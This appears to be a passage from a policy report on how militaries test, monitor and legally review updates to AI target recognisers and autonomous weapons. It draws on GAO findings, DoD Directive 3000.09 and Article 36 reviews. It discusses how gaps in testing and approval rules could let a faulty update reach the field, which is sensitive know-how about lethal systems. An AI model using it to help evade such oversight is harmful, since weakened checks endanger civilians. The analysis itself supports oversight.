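Until the new version has proved reliable, engineers can send its extra detections to analysts in a separate queue, marked as coming from an unproven version, and commanders can require stronger confirmation for them.

In a limited release, one unit gets the new version while a similar unit keeps the old one. The trial should include difficult ground, such as a town. Commanders can also restrict the new version to one class of target or require two reviewers. They have fewer choices with an autonomous weapon. Its users could first test it on a range with inert warheads, then require an operator's confirmation until the results justify removing that step.

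Monitoring requires a record of the version, threshold, image, score and human decision for each nomination. Without the version number, nobody can later tell which change caused a fault. A daily check with known objects takes little effort. Crews could drive one of their own ambulances past the sensor, much as the Iranian unit could have checked its alignment against an aircraft in a known position.

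Stop conditions work best when the responsible authority writes them before release, while nobody is yet defending the new version. One confirmed nomination of an ambulance or a clinic might be enough to trigger a stop. Other conditions can be statistical. If reviewers normally reject 11 per cent of alarms and nothing has changed, they would reject more than 35 in a batch of 200 only about once in 500 batches, so 36 rejections would justify a pause. A sudden fall in rejections also deserves attention, because tired reviewers may have started to approve everything.

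Staff need to rehearse rollback, the return to an earlier version of the model, because the old model may not work with a database that the new version has altered, and a supplier may have withdrawn it. Rollback also doesn't remove targets that the faulty version has already put on a list, so staff have to find and recheck them. If the old version cannot find the enemy's new disguise, commanders may prefer to rely on human analysts for a while. For munitions, staff have to know which software version is in each crate, and they cannot stop a weapon that is already in flight and out of contact.

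### Why strikes teach so little

Targeting errors can be harder to discover than wrong totals at an online shop, which customers report, because a strike may burn the best evidence of what the object was. Analysts can often see from the air that a vehicle is destroyed, but not whether it carried soldiers or farm workers, and investigators may have no access to the site. Because the US military disputes Barakat's account of the 2019 attack in Syria, outsiders cannot tell whether to record that detection as a success or a failure.

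If investigators establish the truth about 20 of 100 strikes and find one mistake, a report that treats the other 80 as correct would give an error rate of 1 per cent. The rate among the resolved cases is 5 per cent. The real number of mistakes could be from 1 to 81, and the unresolved cases may well differ from the resolved ones. An accurate record would put the 80 unresolved cases in a third category, "unknown".

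If developers retrain a model on strike records and label every destroyed vehicle as a confirmed target, the model learns to repeat its own mistakes, and tests built from the same records will score those mistakes as correct. The records also omit many missed targets, because analysts seldom look at objects that the system did not flag.

Much of the useful feedback has to come before an attack. Staff can randomly sample both objects the system nominated as targets and objects it ignored, and check them with other sensors, recent pictures or people who know the place. Claims from residents and aid organisations can add cases that the military's own sensors missed.

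### The October 2026 review of ten Pentagon projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, gives a little more detail on how much monitoring the Pentagon plans for its own AI systems. It examines how the department applies its policy of "Responsible AI", a set of principles and practices meant to make systems lawful and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services and intelligence agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

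The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, six priorities the department set in 2021.

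The three "don't know" answers do not show that those systems lack monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction, and that some projects were at an early stage. But monitoring requires systems to record the right data, which is easier to design early than to add later. The seven positive answers describe intentions, and the survey did not test whether the monitoring would detect a fault or whether anyone could stop the system.

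GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the real total was higher. The answers were also more than a year old when GAO published them, although it updated its project descriptions to March 2026.

Two obstacles named in the survey directly affect regression tests. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the review, reports that the Marine Corps had no Responsible AI tools in its classified environment, and that the Air Force found the data and algorithms behind suppliers' models opaque. Without tools in the classified environment, testers may have to use unclassified pictures in place of real ones. They also cannot check whether a supplier trained its model on their test images if the training data is hidden.

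The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include promoting rigorous testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that a council meant to help different parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of 64 planned pieces of work remained unfinished in April 2026. GAO explains that the department leaves most of the practical work, including testing, to the services and agencies. The division was supposed to help them do this work consistently.

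The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. A GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

### Guidance and the operational test office

US guidance already calls for many of these tests. Under Directive 3000.09, testers use regression tests, automated where feasible, to confirm that an autonomous weapon's critical safety features still work. They also look for new operating states, such as a new way of moving from searching to firing. Retraining a recogniser can change which vehicles it flags without changing any operating state, so testers also need to compare individual cases. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in February 2025 it added a guidebook on testing during development.

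GAO considers the wider rules for testing weapons out of date. It recommended that the Pentagon require repeated rounds of testing, continuing input from users, and the use of digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 gives priority to speed, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly is a greater danger to the country than imperfectly aligned AI. That argument has some force when an enemy changes its disguises every week, but the military still needs to know which objects an update adds to the system's targets.

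DOT&E, the office that wrote the F-35 reports, has lost much of its capacity to oversee testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. The number of posts had risen to 45 by September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended, but the number per civilian post still rose from about two to almost four.

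Staff told GAO that they now covered subjects outside their background, and mentioned gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which is needed to judge a threat library like the F-35's. They also worried that the services could use faster purchasing routes to avoid tests required by law. In February 2026 their office was monitoring only 15 of about 110 programmes on one such route. GAO identified a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case in which this had happened.

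Outsiders can no longer follow these problems as they once could. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reported that on 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine the details into profiles of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for details such as which signals a threat library handles badly. But the law requires the office to publish the reports it sends to Congress, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The public could also have learned from a summary without technical details whether the reprogramming laboratory ever got its equipment.

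## When a changed weapon needs a new legal review

Tests can measure how an update changes a recogniser's outputs, but someone also has to decide whether the changed weapon is still lawful. More than 170 states have accepted a treaty duty to check new weapons against international law. It is hard to say when a software update turns a munition into a new weapon, because the updated munition may look the same as the one a state's lawyers approved.

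### Who has to review weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If the law would prohibit every use, the state may not field the weapon, and if only some uses, the state must restrict them. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review*, explains that a state buying a weapon cannot rely on the seller's legal opinion or another government's. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to consider every possible misuse.

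Few states seem to carry out these reviews. Buchan cites a 2019 article that counted fewer than 20 known to do so. The United States and Israel do, though neither is a party to the Protocol. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a customary duty.

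Some lawyers think another rule requires these two states to review new weapons. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure that others respect it, and the ICRC argues that this includes such reviews. Buchan partly agrees. He thinks the rule requires every state to check a weapon before fielding it, but only against the law of armed conflict. Article 36 goes further, applying from the first study of a weapon and covering all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

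### The American test

Directive 2311.01 sets out the Pentagon's law of war programme and dates from July 2020, according to the Pentagon's register of rules, *DoW Issuances*. It requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, as McKee and Colclough explain in their Lieber Institute article on updates in the field. Army Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), sets the U.S. Army's procedure and also covers cyber weapons and equipment that the Army buys off the shelf or fields quickly.

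Army lawyers must give a legal opinion on a weapon before anyone fields it. According to McKee and Colclough, the regulation makes that opinion invalid if soldiers later modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, and the Army's National Security Law Division must then review the weapon again.

The directive seems broader than the regulation because it covers every modified weapon. One way to reconcile them would be for a lawyer to look at each modification but write a full new opinion only for substantial changes. Either way, someone has to tell the lawyers about the change. If an operator lowers a threshold with a slider, as early users of Maven could, the lawyers may never hear of it.

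Older rules give some idea of what "intended use" and "anticipated effects" include. In its answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) listed the information that reviewers received. The Air Force's lawyers could ask for a statement of intended use, "such as types of targets", and for the expected effects, including test results and computer modelling. The Navy's lawyers received a comparison of the weapon's accuracy with that of similar weapons already reviewed. The department warned that the Air Force was revising its rules, so today's requirements may differ. Still, it is reasonable to infer that a weapon's use includes the kinds of object it attacks, and that its effects include how often it hits the wrong ones.

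Even a new review may not settle whether an update is acceptable. American reviewers ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. The Department of Defense explained in 2017 that questions about targeting generally don't determine whether a weapon is lawful, because the answers may depend on the facts of a particular operation. If an update raised a recogniser's error rate on ambulances from 1 to 6 per cent, as in the invented test described earlier, reviewers might well conclude that the weapon was still not inherently indiscriminate. They could then approve an update that had failed a regression test.

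### Four changes to a tank-finding weapon

Suppose Army lawyers have approved a loitering munition for attacks on tanks, and developers then change its recogniser in one of four ways. How the Army would decide each case is inferred from the test that McKee and Colclough describe.

Suppose a munition misses tanks at dusk because a programming error darkens every image twice, and a developer removes the error. The intended use is the same, and the weapon now performs more like the one the lawyers thought they were approving, so their original opinion probably stands. Buchan gives a similar example, in which engineers make a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. But the corrected munition will detect more objects of every kind at dusk, possibly including lorries. Testers need to check this before anyone calls the correction minor. They should also find out whether the error was present in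 the tests the lawyers relied on.

**Retraining on the same class.** Developers retrain the recogniser to find tanks covered with tyres. The munition still attacks only tanks, so its intended use has not changed, but its effects may have. There is a good case for keeping the existing legal opinion if the new version makes no more mistakes on lorries and ambulances than the old one, and for a new review if errors on ambulances rise from 1 to 6 per cent. However, the legal test sets no threshold for a substantial change. McKee and Colclough want the Army to define this more strictly and to consider when retraining against new enemy tactics requires a review. Lawyers cannot judge whether the effects have changed substantially until somebody has measured them, so the regression test has to come before the decision on whether to hold a review.

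If developers add a new class of target to a munition, such as supply lorries, they change its intended use, so a new review is necessary. For smaller changes, the need for a review may depend on how broadly the lawyers worded their first opinion. If they approved attacks on "armoured vehicles", the developers could arguably add troop carriers without a new review, but not if the lawyers approved attacks on "tanks".

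A tank is legally a military objective by its nature, but a civilian lorry becomes one only in certain circumstances, such as while it carries soldiers to the front. The ICRC warns that a weapon designed to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

If developers extend a target profile from tanks to the soldiers standing near them, the weapon plainly needs a new review, because people have protections that vehicles lack. Nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC doubts that a general target profile can recognise all the signs, since soldiers surrender in many ways and states disagree even about whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate. Reviewers would also have to look at the warhead again. Buchan notes that the rule against unnecessary suffering can forbid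 an incendiary weapon against people while allowing it against structures and empty vehicles.

Changing one number can decide whether a landmine is lawful. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines covers mines that a person sets off, but not anti-vehicle mines. Lowering a mine's trigger weight from 150 kg to 10 kg could turn it from a weapon that the treaty's parties may use into one that the treaty bans.

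### Where lawyers disagree

Lawyers disagree most about the first two kinds of change. Buchan's test, which is close to the American one, considers an existing weapon "new" when someone makes a material change to it, and he would decide case by case what is material. For instance, he would require a new review if programmers took software that defends a state's own computer networks and modified it so that it could attack the enemy's.

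The ICRC's October 2025 position is stricter. It requires states to conduct a new review whenever someone modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function or effects. For an autonomous weapon, this includes any change in functioning that affects how it selects or engages targets, such as a change that results from machine learning. Developers retrain a recogniser to change which objects it selects, so on this view the update for disguised tanks needs a review even if tests find no new mistakes. Read literally, the position would also cover the dusk correction and any movement of the threshold. A British statement from 2016, which Buchan quotes, similarly promises further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

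Australia's 2024 guide extends the legal review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. Buchan rejects continuous review because Article 36 covers only new weapons. But he accepts that an unaltered weapon may need another review if the law changes, for example when the state joins a new treaty.

The stricter view would require much more legal work. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* names nine states with formal review procedures, including the United States, Australia and Germany, and calls them exceptions. It warns that new and modified weapons arriving for review during a war can strain these procedures. The article says every review should still be systematic and meet a minimum standard, but need not involve much paperwork. McKee and Colclough suggest delegating some reviews to lawyers closer to the fighting.

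### Small changes that add up

A series of small updates can gradually make a recogniser worse, as described earlier for ambulances, and this is also a legal problem. If each update made the recogniser 20% more likely than the previous version to mistake lorries for tanks, perhaps nobody would call any single increase substantial, but after ten updates the error rate would be about six times what it was when the lawyers approved the weapon.

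The purpose can change gradually in the same way. Developers might extend the target profile to tanks covered in tyres, then to tanks under nets, then to tanks under hay. They would still describe the target as a tank each time, but the profile could end up fitting almost any large vehicle with a covered load.

Whether a series of small changes amounts to a new weapon depends on which earlier version lawyers compare the latest one with. They may never find a substantial change if they compare it with the previous version, but they will eventually find one if they compare it with the version covered by their last opinion. According to McKee and Colclough, a substantial modification invalidates the "original legal opinion", which suggests the second comparison, although neither their article nor Buchan's discusses accumulated changes. The second comparison also fits the purpose of Article 36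 better, because an opinion about one version cannot establish that a later version with six times the error rate is lawful.

The best argument for reviewing weapons throughout their service is that small changes can add up, but this does not mean every small update needs a full review. Lawyers could instead receive a running comparison of the current version with the one they last approved, and revisit their opinion when the total change becomes substantial.

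### Systems that keep learning in use

Some systems could keep learning after soldiers start using them, so they would change without a developer releasing an update for lawyers to examine. The ICRC is especially concerned about weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, because they may apply force in ways the user did not foresee. It concludes that such weapons are likely to be indiscriminate by nature, in which case a legal review would have to reject them.

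A reviewer who disagreed would still need evidence about how the system will behave. The ICRC thinks reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain how an autonomous weapon functions. Buchan warns that a good test record may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can give a technical explanation for it. Luck is unlikely to explain success in a large, well-designed test, but he is right that such a test reveals much less about conditions the system has never met. If experts cannot satisfy the reviewers, Buchan expects the reviewers to restrict the system to defensive use or stable surroundings, require direct human control, or prohibit it.

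Engineers could make review possible by separating learning from use. The approved version would control the weapon while a copy learned from new images. When the copy was ready, testers and lawyers could review it like any other update.

Alternatively, lawyers could approve limits on future changes in advance, much as the FDA approves plans for updating medical devices. The system might be allowed to improve its recognition of tanks but not to add target classes, lower its threshold or operate outside a stated area. These limits would not be enough, because retraining on tanks can change how a recogniser classifies ambulances. Someone would still have to test each new version before the weapon used it, which is impossible if the weapon learns during the attack.

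### Whether decision-support systems count

Article 36 applies to weapons, means and methods of warfare, and lawyers disagree about whether software like Maven is any of these. A target recogniser inside a munition is easier to classify. The Netherlands and Switzerland have stated that reviewers must consider a targeting sensor if it is a critical part of a missile system. Buchan treats Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, as one weapon system because it goes from identifying a rocket to intercepting it in an unbroken chain. With decision-support software, by contrast, a person comes between the software's proposal and the attack.

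Buchan argues that systems which propose targets are means of warfare. The definition of "means" he adopts includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. This covers Lavender and two other Israeli systems: Gospel, which identifies buildings as possible targets, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. In his view, they qualify even though people make the final decision, because they help those people find what to attack. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify. Buchan also cites the lawyer Klaudia Klonowska, who concluded in 2020 that decision-support systems are at least methods of warfare and so require review.

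The strongest reason to review these systems is that some errors are visible only across many cases. An analyst who checks one name cannot tell that one in ten names on the list is wrong, or that a lower threshold has added hundreds of police officers. Reviewers could look for these patterns before anyone used the list. Without such a review, each check might look adequate while the software recommended many civilians for attack.

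The strongest argument on the other side is that software that proposes a target harms nobody until a person decides to attack, and the law already binds that person. American practice is consistent with this view. The Department of Defense said in 2017 that it had no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare, although its lawyers advised on them where appropriate. Its policy also provided legal advisers at all levels of command and required certain senior commanders to have lawyers check their plans and rules of engagement. A broad definition also raises a practical problem, because satellite photographs, phone records and spreadsheets all help people choose targets, and a state that called every such tool a means of warfare might have to review ordinary office software. Buchan's line between navigation and targeting is not always clear either, since the same map can serve both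 purposes.

For parties to the Protocol, Buchan has the better argument about systems that nominate targets, because Article 36 expressly covers more than weapons. The difficulty of drawing a line is a reason to review minor tools briefly or not at all, but it does not justify exempting software that ranks people for attack.

The position is less clear for the United States, which Article 36 does not bind. McKee and Colclough mention another rule, Directive 5000.01, which requires information systems acquired by the Pentagon to comply with international law too. This might cover Maven even if it isn't classed as a weapon. But the three standard questions for weapons would be of little use in judging a language model that leaves a clinic out of its summary. The ICRC's 2025 paper does not resolve the dispute because it does not cover decision-support systems.

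The dispute affects which changes lawyers see. A party to the Protocol that replaced the language model in a system like Maven would have to ask whether this was a material change if it accepted Buchan's view, but could treat the replacement as an ordinary software purchase if it didn't. If the Israeli army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative until Lavender's list included civil defence workers, as the officers described, it made a new group of people potential targets. That would be a material change under Buchan's approach, though Israel is not a party to the Protocol and its military denies using AI to identify militants.

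### What review leaves to each attack

Even a recent and thorough review cannot establish that a particular attack is lawful. Reviewers consider how armed forces normally expect to use a weapon, while commanders must consider the actual place, time and target. Under the principle of distinction, commanders may attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Commanders must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective.

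"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the law allows less checking when an incoming missile is seconds away than when planners have a week. The ICRC says that the information must be up to date and that commanders must keep collecting it until they launch the attack, and afterwards if they can. Planners who rely on a ten-year-old database entry when newer satellite pictures are readily available would have difficulty meeting this standard, regardless of what lawyers had decided about the missile used in the attack.

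Experience with the old version may no longer apply after an update, so a commander deciding how much more to check needs to know whether a regression test found more mistakes on lorries and whether anyone has lowered the score threshold. Under Additional Protocol I, an object normally used for civilian purposes is presumed not to be a military objective if there is doubt. A score above the threshold does not remove that doubt, because someone may have set the threshold without considering the legal standard.

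The ICRC considers that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, so the user must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. In the ICRC's view, activating such a weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it, and which ones, would be an indiscriminate attack. A commander who launches a retrained munition before anyone has checked what the update added to the objects that can trigger it could lack this knowledge. On this view, comparing the old and new versions helps the commander comply with the law.

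An update can also affect proportionality without causing any recognition errors. Suppose the retrained munition can now find tanks parked between houses, which the old version missed. Every new detection is correct, but more civilians live near these tanks than near those on open roads. A test that only counted right and wrong labels would show an improvement. The user would have to reassess the expected civilian harm and perhaps keep the munition out of towns.

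The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may require a commander to use a different weapon if doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. The same reasoning could apply to two versions of one weapon. If no disguised tanks are in the area and the older recogniser makes fewer mistakes on ambulances, the commander may have to use it.

Legal reviews can help with these decisions by attaching conditions. In an example from Buchan, tests show that an armed robotic vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians well when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, and much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders. An update that improves the vehicle's performance in rain but reduces it in bright sun may make the checklist wrong. So even if an update needs no new legal opinion, someone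 should check that the conditions attached to the old one still fit. According to the Department of Defense's 2017 answers, American reviewers could not normally impose conditions on their own authority, but they could recommend training or changes to the rules of engagement.

The ICRC regards legal reviews as essential for all states, including those that have not joined the Protocol, but not as sufficient. A rigorous review should already lead states to reject some autonomous weapons and restrict others. But the ICRC notes that states disagree about which limits existing law imposes, so two states could review the same weapon and reach different results. It therefore wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only targets that are military by nature, and would limit where, when and for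 how long armed forces could use them. Under such a treaty, developers could still retrain a munition to find disguised tanks if its effects remained predictable, but they could not add civilian lorries or soldiers to its targets.

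## Who must approve a change under current military rules

A changed American weapon may need other approvals besides a lawyer's. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires tests after a change and, for some autonomous weapons, a new decision by three of the department's top officials. The department published the directive in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in 2023. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one available to the public.

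### From a "regression test" to the "best-available" methods

Both versions of the directive cover changes made after initial operational testing, in which troops try a new weapon in realistic conditions. The 2012 version required "a regression test of the software" to confirm that critical safety features had not become worse, using automated tools whenever feasible. The 2023 version has the same aim but no longer uses the term "regression test". It says testers must use the "best-available DoD means and methods" and gives modelling and simulation as examples of automated tools.

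The newer wording suits trained recognisers better. A programmer could arguably satisfy the 2012 version by rerunning a file of old cases, whereas the best available check of a recogniser may also include fresh images, separate results for ambulances and a trial with working analysts. But the older requirement was easier to enforce, because an inspector only had to check whether the programme had a regression test. Under the newer wording, a manager with one week and an old simulator can argue that the simulator was the best means available, and the directive contains no standard for rejecting that argument.

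The scope of the requirement also depends on the phrase "critical safety features", which the 2023 glossary does not define. Engineers would naturally think of the arming switch, the abort command and the timer that makes a lost munition destroy itself. The ability to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier also protects people, but it depends on many of the model's weights and appears on no parts list. If the test plan treats errors on ambulances as a safety matter, the requirement covers them. Otherwise, testers could claim to have complied without testing the system on any pictures of ambulances.

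The directive also does not set an acceptable error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it expressly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. That is reasonable for a weapon, but someone still has to choose the level. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so any numbers would be in other documents. The directive's definition of an unintended engagement covers unacceptable collateral damage as well as mislabelled targets, so an update that correctly finds tanks between houses could still lead to one.

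The rules are less clear about who decides that a change needs tests. In the 2023 version, the sentence on testing later changes includes the phrase "as directed by the DOT&E", the Pentagon's operational test office. Read narrowly, this would make the tests depend on an order from an office that has lost most of its civilian posts. But another paragraph requires the armed services to test any changes after the initial trial, so a service could not skip the tests just because it received no order. It would still have considerable freedom to decide which tests were "appropriate".

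The clearest improvement in the 2023 version concerns changes outside the software. The services must now watch for changes in the design or the operational environment that call for more testing. For weapons that need senior review, officials must also confirm before fielding that someone will monitor the weapon's surroundings, its input data and how troops use it. The 2012 version had no such requirement. Moving a recogniser from open desert to a town can now call for new tests.

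### Operating states and the moves between them

Both versions require testers to look for new "operating states", which describe what the system is doing at a given moment, such as searching or attacking. A state transition matrix is a table of the moves the system can make from one state to another. Here is one for an imaginary loitering munition that needs an operator's confirmation before it attacks.

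| From | To searching | To tracking | To attacking | To aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking | Yes | – | Only after an operator confirms | Yes |
| Attacking | No | No | – | Yes, while the radio link works |
| Aborted | No | No | No | – |

If a programming mistake changed the "No" under "To attacking" in the top row to a "Yes", the munition could attack something it had never tracked and no operator had confirmed. Testers can search for such mistakes systematically, because four states allow only 12 moves between them. Twenty states would allow 380, which is one reason to use automated tools. The 2012 version required the regression test to identify changes in the matrix as well as new states. In the 2023 version, the operational test office can order extra tests of each new or revised state, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational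 test of the whole weapon.

This kind of analysis suits problems like the one that killed the F-18 pilot in 2003. A table of states would have shown that, with the launchers on standby and Patriot in automatic mode, the order "ready" alone allowed a launch against any track the computer classified as hostile. However, the Army had changed a procedure, not the software, so a team that checked only software updates would not have drawn up the table.

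Retraining a recogniser may leave every cell in the table unchanged, so the table cannot reveal regressions. The 2023 version also requires testers to identify "other relevant changes", which could include regressions, but it does not expressly require them to compare the old and new recognisers object by object.

### When senior officials must decide again

An autonomous weapon that falls under senior review needs approval twice, from three officials each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development begins, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before the weapon enters operational use.

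Before development, the three officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to objects that are not targets, that the programme has plans for realistic tests, and that it has completed a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions and that lawyers have finished their review.

The 2012 version did not specify when these officials had to review a modified weapon again. The 2023 version lists five kinds of difference that can require a new review. The examples here apply them to a munition that officials approved for attacking tanks in open desert.

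| What differs from the approved weapon | Example |
|---|---|
| System algorithms | Developers install a different kind of recogniser |
| Intended missions | A munition for defending a border is sent deep into enemy territory |
| Intended operational environments | Commanders want to use it in towns |
| Intended target sets | Developers add supply lorries |
| Expected enemy countermeasures | The enemy starts to cover its tanks with tyres |

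A difference on this list requires a new review only if it is substantial and takes the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. If the officials approved the munition for "tanks, including disguised tanks", the tyres may not require a new review. If they based their approval only on tests against undisguised tanks, there is a good argument that the update needs a new review, first before formal development and again before fielding.

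The list does not clearly cover regressions. Suppose retraining causes the munition to attack buses by mistake. Its engagement set has grown, but its *intended* target set still consists only of tanks, so the trigger for changes to intended targets does not apply. The trigger for changes to algorithms might apply, but the directive does not specify whether it covers changes in how a model is built or in how it behaves. The retrained drone detector described earlier would count as a minor update on the first reading and a substantial one on the second.

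The directive is clearer about gradual change than the rules for legal review are. Its baseline for judging a modified weapon is the version that officials previously approved, not the most recent one. Small updates that add up to a substantial difference could therefore require a new review, if someone keeps the approved version and its test results for comparison.

The service that owns the weapon first judges whether an update needs senior review, because it is responsible for submitting weapons that need approval. A working group of officials from the policy, acquisition, research, legal and testing offices, among others, can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service, command or agency asks. A service that wants its update quickly has little reason to ask if it thinks the answer might be yes. The directive says Pentagon guidance must require programmes to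 document a decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review. It does not require the same for a decision that an update stays within an earlier approval, so investigators might later find no evidence that anyone considered the question.

### Weapons that are exempt

Many weapons never go to the three officials, whether new or modified. The 2023 version exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
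- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select objects and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

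The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new since 2012. All these weapons must still go through testing and legal review.

Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the exemption for defending bases. If the US Army now changed the criteria Patriot uses to recognise anti-radiation missiles, the three officials would probably not have to approve the change. The exemption makes sense because a missile may arrive within seconds and a supervisor can intervene. But it depends on what the weapon is meant to attack, and the loss of the Tornado showed that a weapon can attack something else.

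Whether the tank-finding munition needs senior review depends on how commanders use it. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group of targets, but not a particular model of tank. If an operator selects a column on a certain road and the munition attacks only that column, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. If the operator sends the same munition to look for any tank of that model within 20 km, it is autonomous and needs the review.

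Some homing munitions lock onto a target only after launch. The directive still exempts them as semi-autonomous if troops use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the selected targets. An update can weaken the basis for this exemption even if the tactics stay the same. Suppose troops fire at a tank column with a farm lorry parked nearby. The old recogniser ignored lorries, but the retrained one sometimes scores them as tanks, so the seeker could now lock onto the lorry. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions, so they need to know what an update changed.

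### Software that is not part of a weapon

The directive covers weapon systems, not everything that helps choose a target. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and unarmed platforms. The 2023 version adds an explicit exclusion for autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. On an ordinary reading, the directive does not cover decision-support software that runs on servers and sends lists to analysts.

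The opposite reading has some support in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system, which includes weapon systems that identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention or rank those already selected. Maven does much of this. But the definition applies to functions of a *weapon system*, and the directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of that term. A recogniser on an armed drone is plainly covered, but the same recogniser on an unarmed surveillance drone probably isn't, even if another aircraft fires at what it finds.

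Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a wider disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. The definition affects whether changes must be tested. An analyst who lowers Maven's threshold may add hundreds of false alarms to the list, but the directive does not require anyone to test the new setting if the software falls outside its scope. The Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets encourage monitoring but are not binding.

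### Fast reprogramming and urgent waivers

The 2023 version also requires testers of AI-enabled weapons to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Before a weapon that needs senior review is fielded, the three officials must verify that tests have shown developers can reprogram it in time to correct unintended behaviour. Neither requirement was in the 2012 version.

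Fast updates can make a weapon safer. If a recognition error causes a weapon to start attacking ambulances, commanders will want it corrected quickly and may have to stop using the weapon until then. But a demonstration of fast reprogramming does not show that testing is equally fast. A developer might retrain a model overnight but need three weeks to compare it properly with the old version. Unless the demonstration also covers the comparison and approval, officials will not discover this delay until they need an urgent update.

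The directive also sets no time limit for senior review. If armies need some updates within hours, as McKee and Colclough expect, two rounds of approval by three senior officials will often be too slow. Programmes therefore have reason to seek a broad approval at the start, such as one for armoured vehicles under any visual disguise, so that later updates stay within it. That may be acceptable if the officials have examined how the programme will test each update, but it also means they may never hear about a bad update.

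In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The vice chairman or any one of the three under secretaries can request a waiver. The directive does not set an expiry date for a waiver or require a review afterwards.

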